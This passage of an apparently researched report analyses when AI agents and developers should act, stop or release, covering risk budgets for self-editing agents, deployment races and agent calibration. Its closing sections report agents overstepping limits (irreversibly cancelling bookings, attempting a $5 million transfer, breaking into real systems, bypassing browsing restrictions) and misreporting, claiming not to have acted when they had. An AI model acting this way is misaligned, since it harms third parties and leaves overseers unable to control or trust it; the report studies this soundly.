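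For example, suppose the scores of safe and unsafe proposals follow two bell curves one standard deviation apart. A gate that accepts 1 percent of unsafe proposals accepts at most 9.2 percent of safe ones. If it accepts only 0.01 percent of unsafe proposals, it accepts at most 0.33 percent of safe ones. The table gives the largest number of changes such a gate could be expected to accept if every proposal were safe. The middle column is from Scrivens, and the last is a new calculation with a tighter budget.

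| Proposals | Accepted with a total risk of 1 | Accepted with a total risk of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.2 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 33 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 87 | 7.6 |

The impossibility result doesn't cover every case. Scrivens concedes that a gate may meet both requirements if its schedule has a finite total but shrinks more slowly than the theorem requires, as 1/(n ln² n) does. Good changes would still build up very slowly. The result also doesn't apply if safe and unsafe proposals never overlap, or if designers allow only changes from a region they have already checked. It may not apply if changes come from a discrete set. For a run of 100 changes or fewer, a generous budget may allow enough good ones.

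A bigger limitation is that the theorem holds the evidence about each proposal roughly fixed. Under Wu and colleagues' procedure, the agent can gather more data for later proposals. This separates the two bell curves, so the hundredth attempt still has a 90 percent chance of confirming a real improvement. The two papers therefore seem compatible, though this is an inference from their assumptions. Total risk can stay finite while good changes continue, as long as the agent can keep getting more evidence and the available improvements don't become too small.

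Scrivens's own solution is to prove that a change is safe. Suppose someone has verified one version of a system and knows its safety margin m and a limit L on how fast its behaviour can change as its weights change. Any version whose weights lie within a distance of m/L must then be safe too. This check is also a yes-or-no rule, but it uses distance from the verified weights instead of a score, which can fail to separate safe versions from unsafe ones.

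Scrivens tried the check on GPT-2, a small language model from OpenAI, by varying 147,456 added weights. All 50 random changes inside the permitted distance were safe, but so were 92 of 100 outside it. "Safe" meant only that the model's predictions of ordinary text had not become much worse, and Scrivens estimated the limit L from samples, with a safety factor of five. The check also does not test whether a change is useful, so an agent could make endless tiny safe changes without improving.

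### Keeping the ability to learn

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, ask when an agent that edits itself can still rely on learning from examples. They use a standard guarantee from learning theory that enough examples will bring a learner close to the best accuracy available to it, whatever the data look like. The guarantee depends on the capacity of the set of models the learner can choose from, which is the largest number of examples that the set can label in every possible way. With unlimited capacity, a learner can fit every correction it receives without learning a general rule.

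The guarantee provably still holds exactly when the set of all models the agent could ever edit itself into has limited capacity. Capping each version separately isn't enough. An agent that holds a single fixed model at any moment has zero capacity at that moment, but if its edits could lead to any model at all, the set of models it could reach has unlimited capacity.

The two-gate rule accepts an edit only if error on held-out data falls by at least a chosen margin τ plus twice the largest likely measurement error. The new version must also belong to a set of models whose capacity is below a cap fixed in advance. With high probability, every accepted edit then reduces the true error by at least τ. That probability covers the whole sequence of edits because the limit on measurement error holds for all the models in the set at once. The agent therefore needs a large enough set of held-out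 data at the start, but no separate allowance for each edit.

The margin also limits how many edits the agent can accept. If its error starts at 30 percent, the best model under the cap has an error of 10 percent, and τ is one percentage point, it can accept at most 20 edits. After that it stops editing itself permanently, which is more like retirement than any single edit is. An agent with a fixed goal and a smallest gain worth having will run out of good changes, so an unlimited number of them isn't always a sensible aim.

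An earlier version of the paper included small experiments, which the current version omits. In one, an agent that kept enlarging its set of models ended with a test loss of 0.409, compared with 0.350 for an agent whose set was capped. The theory is hard to apply to large models because a neural network's capacity grows with its number of weights. A useful guarantee for a model with billions of weights could need billions of held-out examples. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large networks often learn far better than such worst-case bounds imply, so an agent that loses the guarantee may still learn well.

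### What no automatic gate can promise

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) calls a gate reliable if it never accepts a change that isn't an improvement, and non-conservative if it never rejects one that is. It proves that no program that always finishes can be both for every possible candidate, no matter how much data is available.

The proof builds a candidate that runs the gate on itself, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it, so either decision is wrong. A gate that makes random choices also fails, because it can't be right at least two-thirds of the time on every candidate. Hiding the gate's code makes such a candidate harder to build, but the candidate still exists. The proof doesn't cover gates that consult a person.

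Each guarantee is easy to provide without the other. For example, a gate that rejects everything is perfectly reliable. A gate that requires a proof, like the Gödel machine's, is reliable and lets some improvements through, but Moser and colleagues show that it must miss infinitely many others. These are worst-case results, so they don't show that a gate will often be wrong about the changes an agent is likely to propose. They matter most when whatever proposes the changes can learn to predict the gate's decisions.

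Both promises become possible again if the gate tests a finite number of candidates on what they do within a time limit. It can then run them all. A candidate can no longer defeat the gate by running it inside itself, because that would take longer than the time limit.

But the gate then guarantees improvement only in the score it measures. Suppose an agent can solve all 20 tasks in a benchmark, but too slowly for any of them to count. Each update makes the agent fast enough to score on one task but unable to solve another. After ten updates, the measured score has risen from 0 to 10, while the number of tasks the agent can solve has fallen from 20 to 10. A risk budget wouldn't prevent this, because every measurement was correct. Moser and colleagues suggest periodically retesting with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss.

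A gate is also useless if the agent can rewrite it. Wu and colleagues put the evaluator, the test data and the budget record out of the agent's reach. Wang and colleagues require the gate to stay fixed or change only in ways that keep the same cap. Edits to the gate therefore need separate approval, which is a strong reason to keep an overseer even for an agent that tests its ordinary edits well.

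### A budget instead of a cut-off

The agent can set a separate risk allowance bₖ for each edit k in a series, rather than use the same threshold for all of them. The allowances sum to at most a total budget B, and the agent commits to edit k only when its posterior probability that the edit is sound is at least 1 − bₖ. The chance of ever accepting a flawed edit is then at most B. This applies Wu and colleagues' argument to posteriors, and the bound holds only if the agent's confidence is justified.

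The table gives new calculations of what a 5 percent budget would mean in the testing model, where free tests find flaws at a rate of 0.5 a year and each edit starts out 90 percent likely to be safe. The agent either divides the budget equally among 100 edits or allots B/[k(k + 1)] to edit k, a schedule that allows an unlimited number of edits.

| Edit | Threshold with equal shares | Years of testing | Threshold with no last edit | Years of testing |
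|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.9995 | 10.8 | 0.975 | 2.9 |
| 10th | 0.9995 | 10.8 | 0.9995 | 11.0 |
| 100th | 0.9995 | 10.8 | 0.999995 | 20.0 |

The single-step threshold is still a minimum. The open-ended schedule would allow the first edit at 0.975, but the agent should keep testing until 0.984 because the extra testing is worthwhile anyway. Better tests shorten all these waits. If they found flaws at a rate of 2 a year, the 10.8-year wait would fall to 2.7 years.

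The single-step formula would give a threshold of 0.9995 if the loss from a flaw were 333 instead of 10. That threshold is reasonable if a bad edit could corrupt the agent's values or its tests, but far too strict if the edit affects one task and anyone can reverse it. A designer could therefore apply the budget only to edits that might affect how the agent judges later ones, and use the ordinary threshold for the rest. This requires telling the two kinds of edit apart, which may be difficult when the edits are to a model's weights.

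With a risk budget, the decision depends on two state variables: the posterior for the current edit and the remaining risk. Unlike the posterior, the remaining risk resembles wealth in being a limited stock that the agent can use up. But a worker builds up her savings before a single commitment, whereas the agent starts with all the risk it will be allowed and has less after each edit. If it divides the budget equally among 100 edits, it has to stop after the hundredth, however good the next one looks, unless an overseer accepts a higher total risk.

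## When should a developer delay deployment?

A developer with a finished model must choose whether to release it now or keep testing, much like an agent testing an edit to its own weights. But the developer may also learn from its users, and a rival may release first.

### Flaws that only show up in use

In the testing model, the developer learns about the AI while it is still in the laboratory. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024) favor adopting a powerful technology gradually, so that society has more time to learn about its dangers before relying heavily on it. Joshua Gans (2025) argues that people can discover some harms only by using the technology, so a delay may postpone the discovery along with the harm. He gives the most weight to whether the adoption can be reversed.

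A new calculation shows how much reversibility can matter. In the testing model, the step gains 1 if it is safe and loses 10 if it is flawed, and it is 90 percent likely to be safe. Releasing now therefore loses 0.1 on average. If laboratory tests can't find any of the remaining flaws, the developer learns nothing by waiting, so it should never release.

Now suppose the developer can offer the model to 5 percent of users for a year. If the model has a flaw, the trial has a four in five chance of revealing it. In that case the flaw does 5 percent of the full damage, and the developer withdraws the model. If nothing goes wrong, the developer releases the model to everyone. With a discount rate of 10 percent, this plan is worth 0.59, even if the trial brings no benefits of its own.

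The answer changes if trial users can copy the model and pass it on. Withdrawing it would then achieve nothing, so a flaw would do its full damage during the trial, and the plan would lose 0.17 on average. The trial is worth running if a flaw that surfaces in it does less than about 79 percent of the damage of a full release. Gradual adoption may therefore provide the evidence Gans has in mind with the least loss, provided the developer can still withdraw the model.

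*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm that decides how widely to deploy a technology at each date and can never scale it back. Evidence about whether the technology is dangerous comes from both the passage of time and wider use. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, but it is too eager to deploy because it bears too little of the harm or captures too much of the gain.

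Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit for a regulator who doesn't know how the firm learns or exactly how its interests differ from the public's. At each date, the regulator caps deployment at the level she would choose if she controlled the technology herself, and the cap changes as evidence comes in. The firm may deploy more slowly than the cap allows, and it pays no tax for deploying up to the cap. No other policy gives a better guarantee in the worst case. If there are finitely many levels of deployment, this is also the only policy with that guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to replace later.

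The cap works because a firm that stays below it gives up gains that it values more than the public does. Any evidence that persuades such a firm to hold back would also persuade the public, so the regulator only has to keep firms from moving too fast. The same policy works if delay also gives time to prepare, for example by passing laws or developing defenses.

The drawback is that a firm with good private evidence of safety can't go faster than the regulator's evidence allows. The model also has only one firm, so no competitor can overtake it while it waits.

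### Trying before committing

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) examines when a company that wants to use AI should deploy it. The company can deploy a system now, wait a year, or run a pilot. Deploying has a cost that the company can't recover, and it ties the company to today's models, so the company benefits from only part of next year's improvement. Waiting lets the company see next year's models before it pays. A pilot earns nothing directly but makes the company better at using later models.

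The figures in this numerical example are not from the paper. Deployment costs 1.3, the company would earn 1 a year from today's models, and money received a year from now is worth 10 percent less. A company that deploys now captures a fifth of any later improvement. A pilot costs 0.2 and makes the company 30 percent better at using AI. The table compares two forecasts for next year's models, each with two equally likely outcomes.

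| | Next year's models are 1 or 3 times as good | Next year's models are 1.5 or 3.5 times as good |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Wait | 0.77 | 1.08 |
| Pilot, then decide | 0.97 | 1.56 |

If pilots were impossible, the company should deploy now under the first forecast but wait under the more optimistic one. Tewari calls this the AI waiting paradox, in which faster progress makes AI more valuable but can make waiting more attractive than deploying today's version.

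The pilot is better than waiting whenever the value of what the company learns exceeds the pilot's cost. In the left-hand column, that value is about 0.41. If the system were adaptable enough for the company to capture more than 41 percent of later improvements, the company should skip the pilot and deploy at once.

Tewari, who works at a venture capital firm, is writing about wasted money, not public danger. The company learns about itself from the pilot, which never uncovers a flaw that could hurt anyone else. Still, the point about adaptability should apply to developers. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can patch it after release, so it has less reason to wait than one whose users download the weights.

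### A rival who may release first

The testing model can be extended to include a rival. The extension and its figures are new calculations. Suppose a rival releases at a hazard rate of h a year, which ends the developer's opportunity and costs it L. Releasing first avoids that loss. A developer that never released would therefore lose, on average and after discounting,

A = hL/(ρ + h),

where ρ is the discount rate.

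Compared with never releasing, a safe release now gains G + A instead of G, and a flawed one loses D − A instead of D. The developer also adds h to its discount rate, as in McDonald and Siegel's investment rule. It should release when

p/(1 − p) = (1 + μ/(ρ + h)) × (D − A)/(G + A).

As before, p is the probability that the model is safe and μ is the rate at which tests find flaws. The table uses the earlier values G = 1, D = 10, μ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.1. Without a rival, the threshold for p is 0.984, and a developer that starts at p = 0.9 tests for up to 3.8 years.

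| Cost of being beaten | Threshold if h = 0.1 | Testing from 0.9 | Threshold if h = 0.4 | Testing from 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.972 | 2.7 years | 0.952 | 1.6 years |
| 1 | 0.957 | 1.8 years | 0.911 | 3 months |
| 2 | 0.940 | 1.1 years | 0.866 | None |
| 5 | 0.882 | None | 0.706 | None |

A rival who might arrive soon but would do no damage lowers the threshold only from 0.984 to 0.952. If the developer also loses 5 when the rival beats it, the threshold falls to about 0.71, well below the 0.909 of the original static rule. At a threshold of 0.71, the developer expects to lose 2.2 by releasing, but it releases anyway because it would lose 4 by never releasing.

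Testing still has some value in this case. A developer that had to choose between releasing now and never would release at any probability above 0.55. But if it starts out 90 percent confident and faces a fast rival, a loss of just 1.25 from being beaten would make it skip testing.

The loss L should include only what releasing first would prevent. If the rival will release its model in any case, the harm from that model's flaws is not a reason to hurry.

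The public may also lose less than the developer when a rival wins with a good model, because the developer's lost sales are the rival's gain and users still get a model. Suppose the rival's model would give the public half the benefit of a safe release, so that L is −0.5 for the public. With h = 0.4, the public's threshold is 0.972, compared with 0.71 for a developer that loses 5 by being beaten.

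### Why a shared catastrophe may not slow a race

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that whether a mistake would be a disaster for all rivals makes no difference to when they deploy, although one might expect the shared danger to make them more careful.

Suppose two rivals are racing to deploy a very powerful AI system. Deploying costs I. The system is safe with probability p, in which case the winner gets a prize V and the loser gets nothing. Otherwise a catastrophe costs each of them D, whoever caused it. The expected payoffs are

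pV − (1 − p)D − I for deploying first, and

−(1 − p)D for being beaten.

The catastrophe term, D, appears in both lines, so it cancels when a rival compares them. Each rival prefers to go first as soon as pV exceeds I, however large D is.

The next table applies Tan's formulas to a system that is 90 percent likely to be safe and costs 1 to deploy. It shows the smallest prize that meets each condition.

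| Cost of the catastrophe to each rival | Going first beats being beaten | Going first has a positive expected payoff | Deployment benefits the two together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 12.2 | 23.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.1 | 112 | 223 |

Tan calls the range between the first two prizes in each row the suicide region, because each rival in that range races to deploy even though it expects to lose by deploying. If the catastrophe causes a loss of 100, a prize of 5 is enough to start the race, although the winner expects to lose 6.5. A worse catastrophe widens the region.

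A rival that thinks its own system is safer has even more reason to hurry, and both rivals can think this even though at most one can be right. If the catastrophe is a loss of 100, a rival that believes its system is one percentage point less likely to cause it will deploy even without a prize.

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff. A country that holds its fire can expect peace to continue, so the harm from war counts only against attacking, and the prospect of a worse war is a stronger deterrent. In the AI race, a developer that holds back expects its rival to take the same risk.

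That expectation is the most doubtful part of the argument. If neither rival deployed, there would be no catastrophe, and D would count in full against going first. Tan discusses a RAND model by Abraham and colleagues in which mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from the catastrophe outweighs the advantage of going first. Tan replies that their model describes the choice before a race begins, whereas in an active race each side assumes the other will progress.

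Real races probably fall somewhere in between, with a rival who may deploy soon but not immediately. The extended testing model can represent this. Suppose the rival releases at a rate of 0.4 a year, and its model has a 10 percent chance of causing the same harm D to the developer as a flaw in the developer's own model would. The cost of being beaten is then D/10. These are new calculations:

| Harm from a flaw | Threshold with no rival | Threshold with a harmless rival | Threshold with a dangerous rival |
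|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.984 | 0.952 | 0.911 |
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.953 |
| 1,000 | 0.9998 | 0.9995 | 0.958 |

Without a rival, the confidence threshold for deployment approaches certainty as the possible harm grows. With a dangerous rival, the threshold still rises with the possible harm but never exceeds 0.958, because a worse catastrophe also gives the developer a stronger reason to keep the rival from releasing.

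If the rival's risk were 1 percent instead of 10, the ceiling would rise to 0.996. A developer that shares its safety methods with a rival can therefore justify testing for longer. All this assumes that releasing first stops the rival.

### Changing the payoffs

Tan proposes making the first developer to deploy liable for the harm. Only that developer bears the liability, so it doesn't cancel out. If the liability equals 2D, the total harm to both rivals, each will deploy only when deploying benefits them jointly.

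Nobody could collect such a payment after a real catastrophe. Tan therefore suggests that developers pay a deposit in advance and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. But 2D is the size of a payment due only if there is a catastrophe. A deposit forfeited in either case can be much smaller, at 2(1 − p)D, which is 20 instead of 200 in the example where the catastrophe costs 100. This correction makes the proposal more practical, though the certificate would have to be reliable.

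Sharing the prize also helps, because being beaten then hurts less. To bring the race into line with the rivals' joint interest, the loser's share of the prize has to be

(1 − p)D / [I + 2(1 − p)D].

That comes to 33 percent if the loss from the catastrophe is 10 and 48 percent if it is 100. Tan suggests windfall clauses, which are agreements to share exceptionally large profits from AI. A clear leader seems unlikely to volunteer almost half of its prize, but rivals who don't know who will win might agree in advance to share that much.

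Monitoring can slow a race if it shows that the other side is far behind. Near the end it can speed the race up, since a developer that sees its rival about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system. Tan also doubts that a smaller disaster would persuade the rivals to wait. It might convince them that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought, but the severity of a catastrophe, D, has no effect on when they deploy. A smaller disaster would help only if it led governments to change the payoffs.

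### Bostrom's case for a short pause

Bostrom starts with the harm of waiting. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and a successful launch might give those still alive very long lives. He counts only people now alive, a premise known as person-affecting.

In the timing model, people die at a rate of m₀ a year before the launch and m₁ after a successful one. Safety work reduces the risk of a fatal launch at a rate of r a year. Bostrom's solution can be written as a threshold. The launch should go ahead when the risk has fallen to

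(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

As in Bostrom's simpler model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. Suppose a launch today would have a 50 percent chance of killing everyone, and each year of safety work removes 10 percent of the remaining risk. The threshold for launching is then an 18.6 percent risk, and Bostrom's figures give a wait of 9.4 years to reach it. At that point, another year of safety work would add about 27 years to average life expectancy, but deaths during that year would subtract as much. Waiting raises life expectancy from 700 to 910 years, even though one person in five dies before the launch.

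The figure of 1,400 years has little effect here, though it looks arbitrary and some readers objected to it. If a successful launch made people immortal, the wait would fall only to 9.1 years. Bostrom gets 11.3 years if people discount the future at 3 percent a year, and 6.7 if life after the launch is also twice as good.

Bostrom thinks safety research will go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. His scenarios assume that the risk then falls at 70 percent a year for about 3.6 months, at 25 percent a year for the following year, and more slowly after that. Suppose a system will be ready in five years and would be 50 percent likely to kill everyone if it were deployed today. If safety work removes 5 percent of the remaining risk each year until the system is ready, the best pause is 1.3 years. By our calculation, the risk is 39 percent when the system is ready and 20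 percent at the end of the pause.

Bostrom advises moving quickly until such a system exists, then being ready to pause briefly before deploying it fully. The length of the pause depends heavily on his assumptions, including when safety research would slow down, which nobody has measured. His tables of results repeatedly give pauses of 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years, which are exactly the points at which he assumes that research slows down.

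Bostrom also models safety tests, which change the best plan from a fixed launch date to a rule based on the results. In one scenario, testing raises the average wait from 1.5 to 3.0 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 percent. In another, testing lets systems that pass launch sooner, which shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raises the risk.

A badly run pause could do more harm than good. It might push development into secret or military projects, or let cheap computing power build up, causing explosive progress when the pause ends. It might also become permanent. If the people in charge are always healthy and have decades left to live, each new group may prefer to wait a little longer.

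Bostrom is most comfortable with a pause in which the leading developer uses up its own lead, because it ends when a competitor catches up. He estimates that current leads are a few months, about long enough for the fastest stage of safety research. On his assumptions, that stage removes 30 percent of the risk, and a pause of 1.3 years removes 48 percent.

### Whose lives count?

When Bostrom posted the paper on the forum LessWrong, many readers objected to the person-affecting premise. Jan Kulveit pointed out that besides long and pleasant lives for themselves, people alive today want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Another reader said that the premise largely determines the answer, and that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have gambled humanity's future on slim chances of immortality.

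Bostrom replied that he sees the premise as only one part of a more complicated ethics, and thinks it is useful to work out what each part implies. Some of his earlier papers do the same for views that count everyone who might ever live. He added that people have a reason to wait if they care about their children and a reason to hurry if they care about their parents.

One reader tested the model's sensitivity by assuming that people would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for future generations. The table applies that assumption and some other changes to the case above. All the figures are new calculations except the average person's wait of 9.4 years. Every row starts from a 50 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year.

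| Whose interests count | Launch when the risk falls to | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| A person with 10 years left to live | 48% | 4 months |
| The average person, with 40 years left | 19% | 9.4 years |
| A person with 60 years left | 13% | 12.7 years |
| The average person, giving up 10 percent of life expectancy for future generations | 6% | 19.6 years |
| All future generations | 0.9% | 38 years |

The last row assumes that the only downside of waiting is a 0.1 percent chance each year that humanity dies out for some other reason. A higher chance would shorten the wait, to about 17 years at 1 percent a year.

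The top three rows resemble the retirement models, in which older workers need less wealth to retire. People with little time left accept worse terms because they can't wait for better ones. Bostrom concludes that giving extra weight to the badly off, including the old and the sick, would probably move the launch earlier.

Others objected that the model leaves out the possibility that medicine might extend lives without superintelligence, which would make waiting less harmful. Bostrom considers a case in which death rates fall to their post-launch level as soon as the system is ready, and the best pause in the five-year scenario grows from 1.3 to 6.3 years. But he doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, so his main results in effect assume that it won't happen.

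The model also treats death as the worst possible outcome. Several readers feared worse outcomes, such as permanent rule by whoever controls the superintelligence. Counting these would lower the acceptable risk, perhaps by a lot.

Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, but it does suggest what kind of pause each view would need. A developer a few months ahead of its rivals could manage on its own the wait in the top row of the table. The other waits last years or decades, so they would need an agreement among rivals, and Bostrom sees the greatest danger of a pause becoming permanent in that kind of agreement.

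## How well do current AI agents judge when to stop?

An agent can use a threshold of 0.984 only if it can tell whether its chances are 0.95 or 0.99. Researchers have recently measured how well agents estimate their own chances, and several incidents in 2026 show what agents do when those estimates are wrong.

### Handing over to a stronger model

Shaikh studies a small language model that can stop partway through an answer and hand the question to a larger one. Handing over is the one-time step, and carrying on keeps the choice open. Let B be the estimated chance that the small model's finished answer will be right, and q the larger model's chance of being right. A wrong answer costs L, handing over costs γ, and each further token (a word or part of a word) costs κ. With n tokens still to write, handing over is better than finishing alone when

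B < q − γ/L + nκ/L.

In Shaikh's simulation, q is 0.9, L is 1, γ is 0.15, and each of 40 tokens carries a penalty of 0.002. With these values, the threshold falls from 0.83 after the first token to 0.75 after the last.

This is a static rule, because it compares handing over now with never handing over. The small model starts with a 60 percent chance of being right, so under this rule it hands over 62 percent of questions after one token. The best policy allows for what the next few tokens will reveal. It sets the threshold at 0.02 early on, lets it rise to 0.08, and applies 0.75 only at the end. It hands over 40 percent of questions, compared with 68 percent under the static rule, and gets 96.0 percent right instead of 93.4 percent, at a lower cost.

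Both policies need an accurate B. Shaikh proves that if the estimate is off by e on average, a model using the static threshold loses at most L × e more than one using the true probability. An average error of five percentage points therefore adds at most 0.05 to the loss per question. The added loss is limited because a small error changes the decision only near the threshold, where the two choices have almost the same expected loss.

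That protection weakens if the threshold is wrong. Suppose the small model has finished its answer and uses a threshold of 0.5 instead of 0.75. If its true chance of being right is 0.49 but it estimates 0.51, it keeps the answer, and an error of 0.02 in the estimate leads to a loss of 0.26.

Large errors are worse because a confident mistake looks like a success. When Shaikh made 30 percent of the simulated failures produce the same signals as successes, accuracy fell from 95.2 to 85.7 percent, and the small model asked for help less often.

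The test on real models used two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model that writes programs, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. On 257 short programming tasks, the small version solved 62.3 percent and the large one 80.9 percent. Shaikh estimated B from how uncertain the small model had been about the tokens it had generated so far. By the end of an answer, this estimate ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 76 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent near the start, which is about the same as guessing.

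With a constant threshold of 0.5, the small model handed over 37 percent of the tasks, on average less than a third of the way through its answer. Together the two models solved 74.7 percent. By a new calculation, they would have solved about 69 percent if the same share had been handed over at random, and about 83 percent with a perfect estimate. The actual estimate therefore achieved roughly two-fifths of the possible improvement over random handover.

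Handing over early also took 30 percent fewer tokens than finishing every answer before deciding, for about the same accuracy. (A token from the larger model takes several times as much computing, so token counts understate what each handover costs.)

Shaikh published three predictions before running the experiment. It confirmed that handing over partway is better than deciding at the end for the same number of tokens, and that the estimate improves as the answer goes on. It did not test the third, that the advantage shrinks as the estimates get worse, so only the simulation supports that one. The experiment also used a constant threshold, so nobody has yet shown on real models that the option value in the theory makes a practical difference.

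### Confidence over a long task

Lin and colleagues asked agents at every step how likely they were to complete the whole task. Some agents answered questions by looking up articles, usually in about three steps. Others did household tasks in a text simulation, with a limit of 50 steps. The last two columns show how many percentage points the stated chance of success was above or below the actual success rate of the runs that got that far.

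| Agent and task | Success rate | Early in the run | Late in the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, questions | 66% | −10 | +29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, questions | 72% | +25 | +61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, household | 51% | −12 | +42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, household | 32% | +30 | +83 |

Every agent was far too confident late in the run. In the household tasks, successful runs tend to finish early, so an agent still working after 40 steps has probably failed, but the agents didn't lower their forecasts nearly enough. (The late figure for Gemini comes from only 13 observations.)

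A low average error can hide this problem. Lin and colleagues adjusted the first agent's forecasts, which cut their average error from 12.5 points to under 3 but hardly changed the agent's late overconfidence.

In the household tasks, the step count predicted success better than the agent's stated confidence did. The step count ranked successes above failures 76 percent of the time for Qwen and 77 percent for Llama. Stated confidence did so only 53 percent of the time for Qwen and 29 percent for Llama, so Llama was usually more confident in the runs that failed. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, the best policy depends only on the number of failed searches, and these results suggest that such a simple rule could work well in practice. But on the question tasks, Gemini's confidence was more informative than the step count, so the rule wouldn't work everywhere.

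Good calibration isn't enough either. When Lin and colleagues recalibrated Llama's forecasts, the forecasts matched its success rate almost exactly, but only because nearly all of them had become 11 percent. Whatever threshold an agent used for stopping, forecasts like these would lead it to the same decision in nearly every run, good or bad.

The agents' confidence in individual actions gave little warning of errors. In the Qwen runs that contained an error, the first error came about a third of the way through, and the agent's confidence in that action averaged 86 percent. Only 10 percent of those runs succeeded.

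Three of the four agents use fairly small open models, and Lin and colleagues don't claim the results hold for agents in general. But Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better than Qwen2.5-32B on the same questions and was also more overconfident, so greater ability doesn't seem to fix overconfidence.

### Do agents hold back?

An agent could be bad at stating probabilities and still know when not to act. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software. One task in each pair is fine to carry out. The other differs in one detail that gives the agent a reason to refuse or ask, such as a missing amount or contradictory instructions. The agent has to handle both tasks correctly to score on a pair, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

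Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 17 models, at 59.5 percent, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4 percent. On average, the models carried out 81 percent of the sound tasks but held back on only 59 percent of the unsound ones. Companies have released stronger models since then.

In the testing model, the threshold rises with the possible harm, but the agents showed little sign of this. They refused or asked for clarification 63 percent of the time when the task would change something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and 62 percent of the time when it only called for information. Some of the changes would be easy to undo, so agents may draw finer distinctions that this comparison misses.

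When a user asked for a flight change with contradictory conditions, seven models took the irreversible step of cancelling the existing booking before pointing out the contradiction. In 2.6 percent of all runs where the agent should have held back, it acted and then claimed that it had not. Three models tried to send a $5 million bank transfer, which failed only because the simulated account didn't hold enough money.

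More information would not have prevented most of these mistakes. When the reason to stop appeared only partway through the task, 74 percent of the failures came after the agent had seen it.

The two leading models reached the same score in different ways. Gemini 3.1 Pro carried out 90.5 percent of sound tasks and held back on 65.4 percent of unsound ones, while Opus 4.7 carried out 76.5 percent and held back on 79.0 percent. If nine tasks in ten are sound and carrying out each sound task gains 1, then by this report's calculation Opus is the better choice when carrying out an unsound task loses more than about 9. At a loss of 30, using Gemini is worse than doing nothing, while using Opus is still slightly better.

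Newer Claude and Gemini models in the test were better at holding back than their predecessors, by 13 and 22 points respectively. But the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families became worse at holding back even as they became better at carrying out tasks.

*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of outside notes on Anthropic's tests, also shows improvement within one model family. Claude Mythos Preview took destructive actions in 18 to 25 percent of coding tests, compared with 40 to 48 percent for the older Claude Opus 4.6. The testers wrote the beginning of the model's output, so these rates are weak evidence of how the models behave in ordinary use. Letting agents quit may also help. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) found that agents are safer when they can choose to do so.

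### When the reasoning favors carrying on

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

An agent in that position should ask how sure it is that its environment is simulated. If a step would gain 1 in a simulation but lose 1,000 on a real system, the agent should be at least 99.9 percent sure it is in a simulation before taking that step.

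Claude Mythos 5 kept stating that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not. Anthropic showed the same evidence, one piece at a time, to fresh copies of the model, and these were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. So the model could read the evidence correctly, but not while pursuing the task. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning. It is incompatible with a proper posterior, which is a martingale and so has no expected drift towards the convenient answer.

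Anthropic then edited the record to make it clearer that the surroundings were real, and ran the model again from the same point. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but acted much the same, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. During the incident, it had noted several times that its next step would work whether or not the environment was real. Either this model wasn't comparing a probability with a threshold, or its threshold was so low that ordinary doubt didn't change its behavior.

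An internal research model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a copy. It stopped at once when it noticed its mistake, but in most of Anthropic's reruns it carried on. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when Anthropic added signs that nobody had authorized its actions.

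In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, the model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time. Incidents this serious seem to be rare in practice, since Anthropic searched about 481 million records and found no others. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 also took unauthorized actions in a British government test, where the testers had given it internet access on purpose, not through a configuration error.

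Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes milder cases. Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and bypassed restrictions on data and on its own browsing tool instead of stopping. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide.

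Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal impact. It still cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026), rather than relying on better judgement from the model to prevent more of them.

### A gate that takes account of the stakes

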